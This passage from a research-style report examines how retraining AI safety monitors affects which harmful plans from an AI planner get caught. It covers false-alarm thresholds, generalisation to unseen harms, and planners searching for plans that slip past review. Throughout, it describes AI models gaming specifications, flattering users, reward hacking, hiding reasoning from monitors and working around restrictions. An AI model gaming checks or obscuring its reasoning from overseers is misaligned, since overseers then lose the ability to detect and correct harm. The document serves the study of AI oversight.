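Each additional harmful plan caught brings about 100 more false alarms, which take 34 hours to read. That may be worthwhile if it prevents months of shortages, but only if the network pays for the extra hours. If the staff still have only 177 hours, they can read about a quarter of the alerts. If they choose which to read at random, they would find about 12 harmful plans, so the network would catch fewer than half as many with the better detector as it did before.

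More hours might not solve the problem, because the readers' attention could suffer too. Only one alert in 45 is now real, down from one in 18. The experiments on rare targets suggest that readers will dismiss more of the real ones, although searching for a letter T is different from reading alerts. To take invented percentages, if readers recognised 90% of the real alerts before the update and only 60% afterwards, they would catch 27 harmful plans either way. Storf and colleagues expect even a slightly imprecise monitor to overwhelm auditors, but they did not test this on people.

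The network can avoid much of this by resetting the threshold. The monitor should give each plan a suspicion score, which Storf and colleagues found worked much better than a yes or no when false alarms have to be rare. The network then runs the updated monitor on many ordinary plans and sets the threshold so that it flags 0.5% of them, as the old monitor did. Peng and colleagues held the refusal rate steady this way after fine-tuning. If the updated monitor catches 35 of the 50 harmful plans at that setting, it is a real improvement, with 6.5% of alerts correct and almost no extra work. The network can decide separately whether catching more harmful plans is worth the additional hours.

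The case library is too small for setting the monitor's threshold. Even if the monitor flags none of 200 harmless plans, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 1.5%. The threshold can be set on ordinary plans instead, which are plentiful. They don't need to be labeled first, because so few of them are harmful that the share flagged is very close to the false alarm rate.

A second monitor can also check alerts before people see them. In one version of Anthropic's system, a classifier that uses little compute reads everything and passes about 10% to a stronger one. Google DeepMind's researchers let a probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to a language model. The combination appeared to make fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that such combinations could match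 a language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute. However, if the first stage clears a harmful plan, the second never checks it.

### Rerunning old cases and releasing the update

Before release, the network should test the new version on its older harmful cases and on harmless cases that closely resemble them. The test should include the original supplier plan, although the monitor may have memorized it. Success on one kind of harm is also weak evidence of success on others. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), one fine-tuned monitor missed 0.3% of the cases in one test category and 89.9% in another.

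Sangfor releases new versions by a fixed rule based on F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms. A new version goes live if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system writes new training data. Any other version gets a further round of training. After two failures, people take over. Ming and colleagues report that the system dealt with 14 of 15 threats in two months. Each of the six updates they describe took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The one failure involved a language in which the AI models wrote poor examples.

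The hospital could use this rule with two changes. First, comparing each version with the best earlier one would be safer. Sangfor compares each version with the one before it, so small losses could add up over many updates, although the score for its first threat fell only from 96.7 to 96.2 over five updates. Second, the hospital should limit the number of alerts on ordinary plans. The update in the base-rate example more than halves the share of alerts that are real, yet it would raise F1 from 75 to 94 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans.

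The new version should then run silently beside the old one for a few weeks, with no power to stop a plan. Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system this way on real traffic and found that it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The hospital's staff should read the plans that only one version flagged, especially those flagged only by the old one, because the new one may miss harms that the old one caught.

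Finally, the network should save the old monitor, with its prompt, stored examples and threshold, so that it can switch back. It should decide in advance what would make it do so, such as a week with more alerts than the staff can read. Because Sangfor trains every version from the same base model, it can discard a bad one without carrying its faults into the next. Switching back also restores the original blind spot, so until a better version is ready, a person should check every plan that changes deliveries to the small clinics.

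## Does a retrained monitor catch kinds of harm it was not trained on?

The hospital network has retrained its monitor on the clinic shortages and on variants set in other departments. If the retraining worked, the monitor will flag a staff rota that moves night shifts to the clinics. But the next harmful plan may leak patient data, or meet its savings target by counting the same saving twice, and the training examples included neither. Retraining could make the monitor better or worse at catching such plans, or make no difference.

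### The AutoMonitor-Bench experiment

*AutoMonitor-Bench* tests this most directly. It has 3,010 test items, half of which show an AI model misbehaving in an answer, a program or a piece of reasoning. Each of these has a harmless partner that responds to the same task. The items belong to three families:

- Safety and permission violations (1,172 items) are the easiest to recognise. The model helps with a harmful request, for example, or writes code with a security hole.
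- In sycophancy and bias (962 items), the question comes with a misleading hint, such as a user who says he is certain the answer is D. The model gives up a correct answer for the wrong one in the hint.
- In specification gaming (876 items), the model scores well by exploiting a loophole in the task. One prompt mentions that a review bot reads the author's notes, which tempts the model to write notes that influence its own score.

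The researchers first tested 22 existing models as monitors. Their miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and models with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms.

They then fine-tuned a small open model, with 4 billion parameters, on different parts of a collection of 153,581 examples. Some training sets contained only safety violations, either in code or in answers to questions. Others contained only sycophancy, and one run used the whole collection. No training set was devoted to specification gaming, and the paper calls gaming "unseen" even for the monitor trained on the whole collection.

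A monitor trained on safety violations in code missed 0% of them, down from 59% before training, with only 3% false alarms. But it missed 86% of the specification gaming in code. The monitor trained on the whole collection missed 70% of specification gaming, up from 49% before training. The monitor trained on sycophancy in answers to questions had low miss rates in almost every category, but it flagged between 64% and 93% of the harmless items.

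### A higher threshold or a lost skill?

As with human reviewers, a rise in misses can come from lower sensitivity or from a higher threshold for raising an alert. The researchers repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model and published both error rates for every category, which helps separate these two explanations. The table shows the results for code.

| Training set | Safety violations missed | False alarms on safety items | Gaming missed | False alarms on gaming items |
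|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 39.5% | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| Safety violations in code | 0.3% | 2.9% | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| Sycophancy in answers | 5.6% | 76.3% | 15.2% | 79.0% |
| Whole collection | 0.4% | 0.8% | 77.9% | 0.7% |

Training on the whole collection raised the share of gaming programs the model missed from 43.3% to 77.9%, but cut false alarms on honest programs from 46.6% to 0.7%. The untrained model flagged gaming programs only slightly more often than honest ones, so its alerts were almost worthless. The trained model distinguished the two better, and its sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.3 to 1.7.

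That calculation assumes bell-shaped scores, which is risky with rates this extreme, but a simpler check supports the same conclusion. If staff also flagged a random 46% of the programs the trained monitor cleared, the monitor and staff together would flag 46.6% of the honest programs, the same as the untrained model, and 58% of the gaming programs, slightly more than the untrained model's 56.7%. Most of the extra misses therefore seem to come from a higher threshold. *AutoMonitor-Bench* presents the result as a failure to generalise, which fairly describes the miss rate but leaves out this improvement.

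The trained monitor could be more useful when gaming is rare. If 100 of 10,000 programs game their tests, the untrained model flags 57 of them along with about 4,600 honest programs, while the trained one flags 22 along with about 70 honest ones. Staff with time to read 92 alerts would find 22 gaming programs using the trained monitor and about one using the untrained model.

Such an update could still badly mislead the hospital. Its staff would see far fewer false alarms and near-perfect results on the harm the monitor was trained on, and might decide that people no longer need to read the plans. Most of the gaming would then go undetected. Lowering the threshold for flagging a plan might catch some of it, but these monitors gave only yes-or-no answers, so the published figures can't show how much.

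The monitor trained on sycophancy did not improve in the same way. It flagged 84.8% of gaming programs and 79.0% of honest ones, so its low miss rate came from flagging most programs, gaming or honest.

### Why training can narrow a monitor

Fine-tuning rewards a monitor for labelling each training example correctly, whichever feature it uses to do so. If every bad program in the training set has a security hole and no good program does, the monitor can score perfectly by looking for holes and treating everything else as harmless. No training example would show it that programs without holes can also be bad. It would then approve a program that hard-codes the expected test results but has no security hole. Researchers call a feature like the security hole a shortcut, because it gives the right labels in training without capturing what makes the behaviour bad.

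The sycophancy data allows another shortcut. Every sycophantic answer in the test set is factually wrong, because the researchers kept only cases where the model switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. They built the training data on the same principles. A monitor could therefore learn to flag answers that look wrong without learning anything about giving in to a hint. This might explain why the retrained monitor became so suspicious in general, but the researchers didn't examine which features the monitors used.

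*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined this question for probes that read a model's activations. The probes learned to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones and were more than 98% accurate on familiar collections. They caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections. The harm was hardly new, though, since all the collections contained requests that a chatbot should refuse.

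To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the wording around it, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When the researchers reworded the requests to sound less like the harmful ones, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. The probes were much simpler than a language model that reads and reasons about a plan, so a monitor built on such a model may rely less on wording.

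The hospital's audited misses could contain such shortcuts. If most of the misses came from the purchasing department and used the same template, the monitor might learn to recognise the template. The harmless near-twins guard against this for burden-shifting, but they teach the monitor nothing about data leaks, since no pair differs in how it handles patient data.

### Similar harms and different ones

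A monitor's skill carries over better when the new harm resembles the old one. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained detectors on one kind of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) and tested them on others. It scored them on how well they ranked bad cases above good ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors scored 0.75 to 0.77 when trained on sycophancy and tested on a bias towards long answers, or the reverse, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when they were trained or tested on code gaming.

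Bad behaviour also spread from one kind to another. A model trained to game its coding tasks became more sycophantic, and its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing had rewarded it. A planner that learns to exploit one measure may therefore start exploiting others, including ones its monitor was never trained on.

Probes for deception can fail even more badly on a new kind of deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) compared three kinds: deliberately false answers to factual questions, lies told while playing a character, and answers that contradict the model's own estimated belief. On a model with 27 billion parameters, each probe had a ranking score of 1.00 on the kind it was trained on. On the other two kinds, scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.77 and averaged 0.42. That average was 0.55 on a model with 4 billion parameters, so the probes did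 not generalize better on the larger model.

One weakness of this experiment is that the models were instructed to lie. In the set of factual questions, 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers were correct, and the probes scored just as well on those. The probes may have detected the instruction to lie more than the lie itself. A planner that leaves the clinics out of its summary has no such instruction for a probe to detect.

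Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *RH-Detect*. They combined six public collections of reward hacking and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on five at a time, keeping the other for testing. The ranking score improved on five of the six held-out collections, in the best case from 0.745 to 0.984. It fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks, which was also the largest collection, so holding it out left the least training data. The held-out collections shared many kinds of reward hacking with the training data, so the experiment mostly tested the model in new settings rather than on new kinds of reward hacking.

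A change of format lowered scores much more. Training on free-form answers and agent records raised the score on similar material to 0.997, but lowered the score on multiple-choice answers from 0.587 to 0.445. Training on multiple-choice answers lowered the score on free-form material from 0.783 to 0.492. Only the multiple-choice collection contained sycophancy, so the kind of misbehaviour changed along with the format.

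Ranking scores don't depend on an alert threshold, so the drop in these scores reflects a loss of skill. The monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench* seem mostly to have become more cautious about gaming in code, whereas some in *RH-Detect* could no longer tell good from bad. Fine-tuning can have either effect, and the hospital would need suspicion scores from its monitor to tell which had occurred.

Quan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made some of the monitor's errors more confident, even though its average ranking score improved. The network therefore shouldn't treat a very low suspicion score as proof that a plan is safe, particularly when the plan is unlike anything in the training data.

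### Variety, reasons and written rules

One remedy is to train on more varied examples, which can work very well for changes of style. Kumar had the models write in eight styles, including pirate talk and formal academic prose. Probes trained only on ordinary text fell to chance on the 27-billion-parameter model. When the training data also included four of the styles, the probes averaged about 0.98 on the other four.

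This is good evidence for writing variants in different formats and voices, but it doesn't show that training on ten types of harm helps a monitor catch an eleventh. The training run on the whole collection in *AutoMonitor-Bench* comes closer to testing that, since it covered two families and several formats. It appears to have made the monitor more sensitive to gaming in code, but the monitor still missed more than three-quarters of the cases.

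Another approach is to use several specialised monitors. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the best single deception probe beat the baseline by 0.032 on the ranking score. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception, with hindsight, beat it by 0.108. The hospital doesn't know which harm a new plan contains, so it would have to run all its monitors on every plan. If ten monitors each flagged 1% of harmless plans independently, together they would flag almost 10%. The hospital would also still lack a specialised monitor for any harm that nobody had thought of.

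Teaching a monitor to reason before it answers might also discourage shortcuts. Quan and colleagues tested this on School of Reward Hacks, the collection on which ordinary fine-tuning had failed. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving accurate probabilities after reasoning about each case. The ranking score rose by 0.018, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had lowered it by 0.140. However, the gain was not statistically significant, and they tried the method on only one held-out collection.

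Asking a monitor for evidence is different from training it to reason, and can just produce more alerts. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, requiring Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to quote evidence instead of giving only a verdict reduced the misbehaviour it missed from 15% to 7%, but raised its false alarms from 36% to 58%.

Some monitors handle new categories well. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small classifier that highlights the words behind its decision, and reports that it remains robust on categories it never saw in training. The classifier screens requests to chatbots, where the wording often reveals the danger, and words like "hack" and "steal" can indicate many kinds of harm. The hospital's supplier plan contained nothing so obvious, so this result may not apply to plans.

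Writing a rule can also help a monitor with something it hasn't trained on. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that reads the user's own policies. The monitor checked another model's answers against instructions the monitor had not trained on. When the other model corrected its violations, its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. But training a monitor on written policies may improve it only slightly on other tests. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies to the training data raised the score on the matching test from 64.78 to 70.26 and brought only minor gains on two others.

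If the hospital has a rule against sending patient data outside the network, giving the monitor that rule is probably better than hoping that burden-shifting examples will help it catch leaks. Harms that nobody has described need a different method. *Hodoscope* looks for unusual patterns in agents' behaviour without a list of harms and passes them to a person, who decides whether they matter. Its developers judge it by how many actions someone has to read before finding a real problem. Reviewing the patterns still takes staff time, and the method may miss a harm that looks routine.

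### Large monitors updated by instruction

The fine-tuning experiments mostly used one training method on models of 4 or 8 billion parameters. The hospital's monitor is probably much larger, and its first update was a new instruction rather than fine-tuning. The specification gaming was also artificial, because the researchers added temptations such as a bonus for finishing the task today. Real planners may game their tasks in less obvious ways. These results are a good reason to test a large monitor after an update, but its miss rate could differ from the 86% in the experiments.

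Large models often recognise misbehaviour without special training. In *RH-Detect*, the best model without such training had a ranking score of 0.962. However, the four strongest models tested on all the collections were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two collections of long agent records than on the rest. A sixty-page hospital plan may be difficult for similar reasons.

Storf and colleagues provide the best evidence that a prompt can work beyond the examples used to choose it. They used only AI-generated records of scheming (an agent secretly pursuing harmful goals) to select prompts for large models, then tested these monitors on 7,500 records from five more realistic environments. The monitors scored 0.853 and 0.866 on a measure that counts only results with fewer than 20% false alarms, where guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Another monitor, whose prompt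 they optimised on records from the test environments, scored lower, at 0.81.

But the artificial and realistic records all fit the same broad definition of scheming, and the harmful goals in the test were blatant, such as installing a backdoor. The result shows that a general description of scheming can work in new settings, but it leaves open whether an instruction about one kind of harm helps a monitor catch another. The monitors also made mistakes that would matter when reviewing plans, such as accepting a plausible technical reason for a harmful step, or overlooking a suspicious action because the agent had openly described it as harmless.

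Adding examples to a prompt often changes the threshold as well. With a few labelled examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini missed 18% of the misbehaviour in *AutoMonitor-Bench* instead of 36%, but its false alarms rose from 32% to 48%. DeepSeek-V3 missed more misbehaviour but raised fewer false alarms. Only one of the four models in this comparison, all now old, clearly improved. Its false alarms fell from 39% to 29%, and its misses stayed at 30%.

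An instruction doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't erase a skill as fine-tuning can, and the hospital network can remove it at any time. It can still shift the monitor's attention or its threshold. None of these studies gave a large reasoning monitor an instruction about one type of harm and then measured its performance on unrelated types. Most likely, an instruction about sites missing from the summary would help with burden-shifting, do little for data leaks, and leave most of the monitor's other abilities intact. The evidence for this is indirect, so the network should compare the old and new versions on harm types that the instruction doesn't mention, with both set to flag the same share of ordinary plans. Even a good result would apply only to the cases tested, and the planner may not keep proposing plans like those.

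## What happens when the planner searches for plans that pass review?

So far this report has treated the hospital network's planner as a fixed source of plans, some of them harmful. But the network wants the highest-scoring plans and can carry out only those that pass review. Selecting for both a high score and approval favours plans whose harm nobody sees, even if the planner doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

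Suppose the planner drafts 200 ways to cut supply costs. Some save money by dropping duplicate orders, and others by pushing a cost onto people the forecast leaves out. The second kind will often score higher, because the forecast counts the savings but not the full cost. Reviewers reject the plans whose harm they notice. The network then takes the remaining plan with the largest savings, and there is a good chance that this plan does harm that both the forecast and the reviewers missed. Auctions have a similar problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

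### Three routes

The first route is search at run time. The planner drafts many plans for one task, has the monitor check them and submits the best one that passes. The planner doesn't change, so the selection for plans that pass ends with the task.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this with computer programs. Language models wrote up to 200 solutions to each coding task, and the researchers accepted the first one that passed some basic tests. They then used a larger, hidden set of tests to find which accepted programs were wrong. Tasks that needed many attempts tended to be the hard ones, and programs that passed the basic tests were more likely to be wrong on hard tasks. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for each wrong program they accepted, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even when computing time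 was not counted. For some weak models with a high penalty, it was zero. The models are old now, and the stronger ones made fewer of these errors. But the programs only had to pass, whereas the hospital's plans also compete on savings.

Training on reviewers' verdicts is the second route, and it affects every later task. Suppose review stops 50 of the 100 harmful plans in a batch of 1,000 and approves everything else, and the network then trains the planner to write plans just like the 950 approved ones. The harmful share of its proposals falls from 10% to 5.3%, and the alerts stop. But the miss rate rises from 50% to 100%, because the only harmful plans the planner copied were ones that review had approved. If training also rewards large savings, the harmful share could climb again. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with feedback from an imperfect checker may learn to exploit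 its weaknesses.

The third route needs no training on verdicts. The network tries several versions of the planner and keeps the one whose plans reviewers approve most often. The table shows three invented versions that each propose 1,000 plans, and it assumes reviewers approve every harmless plan.

| Version | Harmful plans proposed | Harmful plans approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 50 | 95% |
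| Safer | 60 | 30 | 97% |
| Harder to check | 100 | 90 | 99% |

The network would choose the third version, which does three times as much undetected harm as the second. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often this happens. Relatedly, Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed their models' errors if they had used the same basic tests both to accept programs and to compare models.

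### A worked model of search

Suppose that 6% of the plans the planner proposes would cause harm of type A, 3% harm of type B and 1% harm of type C. Review passes half the plans of each type and all the harmless ones, and every harmful plan scores higher than every harmless one. The network then retrains its monitor on past misses of type A, and the share of A plans that pass falls from 50% to 1%, while everything else stays the same.

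Let q be the chance that a proposed plan is harmful and passes review. Before retraining, q is half of 10%, or 5%. Afterwards it is 1% of 6% plus half of 4%, or about 2.1%. If the planner drafts n plans and submits the best one that passes, the network approves a harmful plan whenever at least one of the n is harmful and passes. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for different amounts of search. It also shows how the chance changes if the network later cuts the pass rates of B and C to 1%, and how many drafts the planner then needs to bring the risk back to 40%.

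| Harm types retrained on | 1 draft | 10 drafts | 200 drafts | Drafts for a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% | Nearly 100% | 10 |
| A | 2.1% | 19% | 98% | 25 |
| A and B | 0.6% | 5.7% | 69% | 87 |
| A, B and C | 0.1% | 1.0% | 18% | 513 |

Retraining on A removes more than half the risk if the planner drafts one plan or ten, but almost none of it if the planner drafts 200. Before retraining, 200 drafts contain on average ten harmful plans that pass. Afterwards they contain about four, so the planner is still very likely to find at least one.

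Retraining also changes the type of harm. If the three types score equally well, an approved plan from 200 drafts does type A harm 60% of the time before retraining and 3% afterwards, while type B rises from 30% to 72%. An audit that looked only for type A would show a large improvement and miss the rise in type B.

This result depends on several assumptions, most of all the one about scores. If harmful plans scored no better than harmless ones, the planner would in effect pick at random from the plans that passed. The risk would then be about 5.3% before retraining and 2.2% afterwards, and it would be almost the same with 10 drafts as with 200.

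The model also assumes the planner can test every draft against the review. Suppose instead that it must choose its best draft and can submit only that one. With 200 drafts, the best one is almost certainly harmful, but review stops half of such harmful plans before retraining and about 79% afterwards. Retraining therefore cuts the risk from 50% to 21%, and it cuts the risk by the same proportion however many plans the planner drafts in private.

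Finally, the model treats the review of each plan as independent. A real monitor tends to repeat the same errors, which makes extra drafts less useful to the planner. Suppose review has a 50% chance of catching every plan of a given type and otherwise catches none of them, and retraining raises that chance to 99% for type A. With 200 drafts, retraining then lowers the risk from 86% to 72%. The search would also be weaker if the drafts were all variations on a few ideas.

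### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, named this problem "nearest unblocked strategy". According to the entry of that name in Arbital, an online reference work, developers who forbid an AI system's top-ranked plan will often get the most similar plan that the ban doesn't cover. In the entry's example, programmers tell an AI to make people happy. It starts planning to give them heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that, and the AI plans to use cocaine instead. They penalize a whole list of drugs, and it considers inventing one that isn't on the list. Each ban seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to consider a wider range of options.

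The argument holds only under three conditions. The AI must be searching for something that meets a goal, so that whatever made the first plan attractive also applies to similar plans. There must be too many similar plans to list. And the developers must be unable to say exactly what they value. Arbital gives noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) as a case where a ban works. If a program may not play in the centre, its developers can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is strategically almost the same as the centre. In chess nobody can list all the good moves, but developers can specify exactly which final positions count as a win, so they don't have to keep patching the program's criteria for good play.

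A hospital's purchasing plans are much more like the drugs than the noughts and crosses board, because there are many ways to leave a small clinic worse off and no exact definition of "worse off" that a monitor could apply.

A commenter named Paul accepts nearly all of the entry's argument but questions how much it matters. He thinks people are unlikely to build a system that maximises a goal and relies on improvised penalties to exclude bad solutions, because that approach looks doomed from the start. But the hospital's arrangement is uncomfortably close to this, with projected savings as the goal and the monitor's patches as the penalties. Arbital suggests letting an AI choose only among kinds of plan that people have actively approved. The network could, for example, limit the planner to changing order dates and quantities with existing suppliers. This would exclude some good ideas, and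 the planner could still do harm by changing order dates.

### Filters that expect a response

Spam filters faced the same difficulty. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game in which spammers can alter their messages to get past the filter. In one collection, a standard filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. After simulated spammers adapted to it, it missed all 481. A second filter, which calculated how a spammer would have altered each message, missed 93 and raised no false alarms among 2,412 legitimate messages. With a different set of permitted alterations, the standard filter missed 408 spam messages and the second missed 164.

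This result suggests that the hospital should train its monitor on the plans its planner would propose next, as well as on those that have already gone wrong. The spam experiment made that unusually easy, because the spammers acted as if they still faced the first filter. The second filter was also built using a list of the possible alterations and how much of a drawback each one was to the spammers, and nobody has such a list for hospital plans.

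In the version the researchers tested, the game never settled over further rounds, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Words the spammers relied on in one round came to look suspicious, so the spammers dropped them, and the words then looked innocent again. This is a good reason to keep old cases in a monitor's training data, as Sangfor does, even when a type of harm seems to have disappeared.

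### When does repeated retraining settle?

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when such a cycle ends. They study predictions that affect what they predict. For instance, if a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects a default, it makes the default more likely. A monitor also affects its own data, because the planner replaces blocked plans with others.

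The theory uses these symbols:

- θ stands for the monitor's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- D(θ) is the distribution of plans that arrive once a monitor with those parameters is in use.
- ε is the sensitivity, which limits how far the plans can shift when the monitor changes. For any two monitors θ and θ′, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's distance", roughly the least work needed to reshape one into the other.
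- γ describes the loss, a measure of the monitor's errors. It is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, so a large γ means that the data clearly favour one monitor.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the plans or the parameters change.

Repeated retraining is certain to settle if

ε < γ/β

In words, the plans have to respond weakly to the monitor, compared with how firmly the data determine the best monitor. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to a single stable monitor by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, five rounds leave at most about 3% of the original distance. If it is 0.9, they may leave as much as 59%. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

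One of their examples shows how badly retraining can fail. A model predicts an outcome by choosing a number from 0 to 1. If it chooses a half or more, the outcome is 0, and otherwise the outcome is 1. A model that retrains on the last outcome alternates between 0 and 1, and its squared error is always 1, the maximum. A model that stayed at a half would have a squared error of only a quarter. The hospital would have the same problem if each year it moved all its attention to the department with last year's misses while the planner's harms moved to another.

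Heavy search probably makes ε large. In the worked model with 200 drafts, a single retraining changed the usual type of approved harm from A to B. A network could estimate ε only by changing its monitor and watching how the plans change, and it would need the outcome audits to see the full change.

A monitor can also be stable and still perform poorly. A stable monitor has the smallest loss of any monitor on the plans that arrive while it is in use, but the best monitor overall may be a different one, with a smaller loss on the plans that would arrive if it were used instead. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because no one sees data that would give them a reason to doubt the model.

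Suppose the hospital's monitor made 50 errors on last year's 1,000 plans, and the network considers replacing it with a stricter monitor that flags every plan without stock figures for the clinics. On the same plans, the strict monitor would have made 300 errors, nearly all false alarms, because hardly any plan included those figures. The network keeps the old monitor, and every later retraining confirms the choice. But if the strict monitor had gone live, the planner would have started to include the figures, and errors might have dropped to 20, which no test on old plans could have shown.

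If the plans respond only weakly to the monitor, a stable monitor can't be far from the best one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes as the plans change. But *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) finds that retraining can miss the best model even when the responses are simple. In its regression example, this happens when the response changes the spread of the data as well as the average. Retraining may also converge badly or not at all when samples are limited, as they would be at a hospital that finds only 18 misses a year.

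The theorem needs two further conditions that a hospital is unlikely to meet. The proof requires a bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks don't have, although *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes related stability results for retraining language models. The basic theory also assumes that the same monitor always receives the same distribution of plans, but when a planner has trained on verdicts, its plans also depend on that earlier training. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the response depend on the population's current state as well as on the monitor, and found conditions under which retraining still converges near an optimal classifier. This suggests that memory alone needn't prevent convergence, but the plans still mustn't change too much in response to the monitor. Even if retraining eventually converges, the organisation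 is using a less than optimal model in the meantime, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out.

### Training against a monitor

The most direct evidence on the second route comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. A monitor read a model's written reasoning during training, and the researchers lowered the model's reward when the reasoning showed that it was gaming its tests. A little of this pressure improved the model's behaviour, but under too much of it the model still gamed the tests and its reasoning no longer showed it.

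Developers have also applied such pressure by accident. In 2026 OpenAI reported that some of the AI graders that set rewards during its models' training had been able to see the models' reasoning. OpenAI concluded that this probably hadn't made the reasoning much less useful to monitors. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that read a draft, mostly agreed. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused.

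Part of that evidence came from comparing graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't. They agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately graded reasoning. All but one of these affected more training samples than the accident had in any released model, and the properties of reasoning that the researchers measured did not change substantially.

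The reviewer still saw a small chance, tentatively 3%, that the accident had taught the models to leave concerning goals out of their reasoning. OpenAI hadn't tested for this effect, and different properties of reasoning may change at different speeds. The comparison of graders could also have missed a very slight influence, and the full training run may be large enough for that influence to add up to more pressure than most published experiments have applied. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of the run, so outsiders can't check this.

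Anthropic has made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. The hospital could just as easily train its planner against its monitor by accident, for instance by sending records of approved and rejected plans to the company that supplies the planner.

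Keeping the monitor's verdicts on reasoning out of the reward may not be enough either. Redwood Research's review notes that rewarding a model only for its outputs can also change its reasoning. A planner rewarded for approved plans might therefore come to explain them in ways that reveal less to a monitor. None of this evidence comes from testing a planner over several rounds against a monitor that its owners keep updating, which is the hospital's situation, so it can't show how quickly the hospital's patches would stop working.

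### Is it worth patching?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, thinks patching can be dangerous. He was responding to OpenAI, which had taken an unreleased model offline because it kept getting around its restrictions, then put it back to work with stronger safeguards. Mowshowitz supports monitoring as one layer of defence, and moving in small steps so that an underlying problem comes to light early. He objects to using those steps to "patch the marginal issue over and over". The new safeguards caught more of the attempts but did not remove whatever made the model try, and he saw no explanation of how they would catch behaviour that nobody had expected.

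In the hospital, the underlying problem is the score. The planner's forecast leaves out harm to the clinics, so plans that hurt them score better than they should. Patching the monitor to catch one such plan leaves the next just as attractive. If the network included that harm in the score, these plans would lose their advantage, and more search would no longer favour them. This is a better fix than any patch to the monitor, but the score can include only the harms that somebody has thought to measure. It will therefore miss some too, quite possibly the same ones the monitor misses.

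Defenders of patching can answer that the early patches remove the harmful plans that score highest. In the worked model, patching A and B still leaves a 69% risk with 200 drafts, but only because type C plans outscore the harmless ones. If type C plans saved less than a good harmless plan, the planner would hardly ever choose them and the risk would be about 16%. Disguising a harmful plan can also remove its advantage. Dalvi and colleagues make this point about spammers, who won't alter a message so much that it no longer sells the product.

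Patches also increase the number of drafts the planner has to search. With all three types patched, it needs 513 drafts to reach the risk it used to reach with 10. This is a real obstacle if testing each draft takes a day of simulation, but a weak one if a draft costs a few pennies, as it may well for a written purchasing plan.

Whether the monitor can catch up depends mostly on how many types of harm there are and on what the planner finds out about the review. With 200 drafts, patching all three types cuts the risk from nearly 100% to 18%. If the planner also has to submit a single plan without trying its drafts on the monitor first, the risk falls to about 1%. If it can try them first, a fourth type that nobody has noticed, which appears in one plan in 200 and passes half the time, would raise the risk from 18% to 50%.

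Mowshowitz partly agrees. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to find a way past an approval system if it gets enough attempts without consequences and can see what the system flags. He thinks a monitor that pauses the session after a suspicious action helps, because the AI then gets only one or a few attempts. He doesn't expect this to keep working once AI systems become much more strategic.

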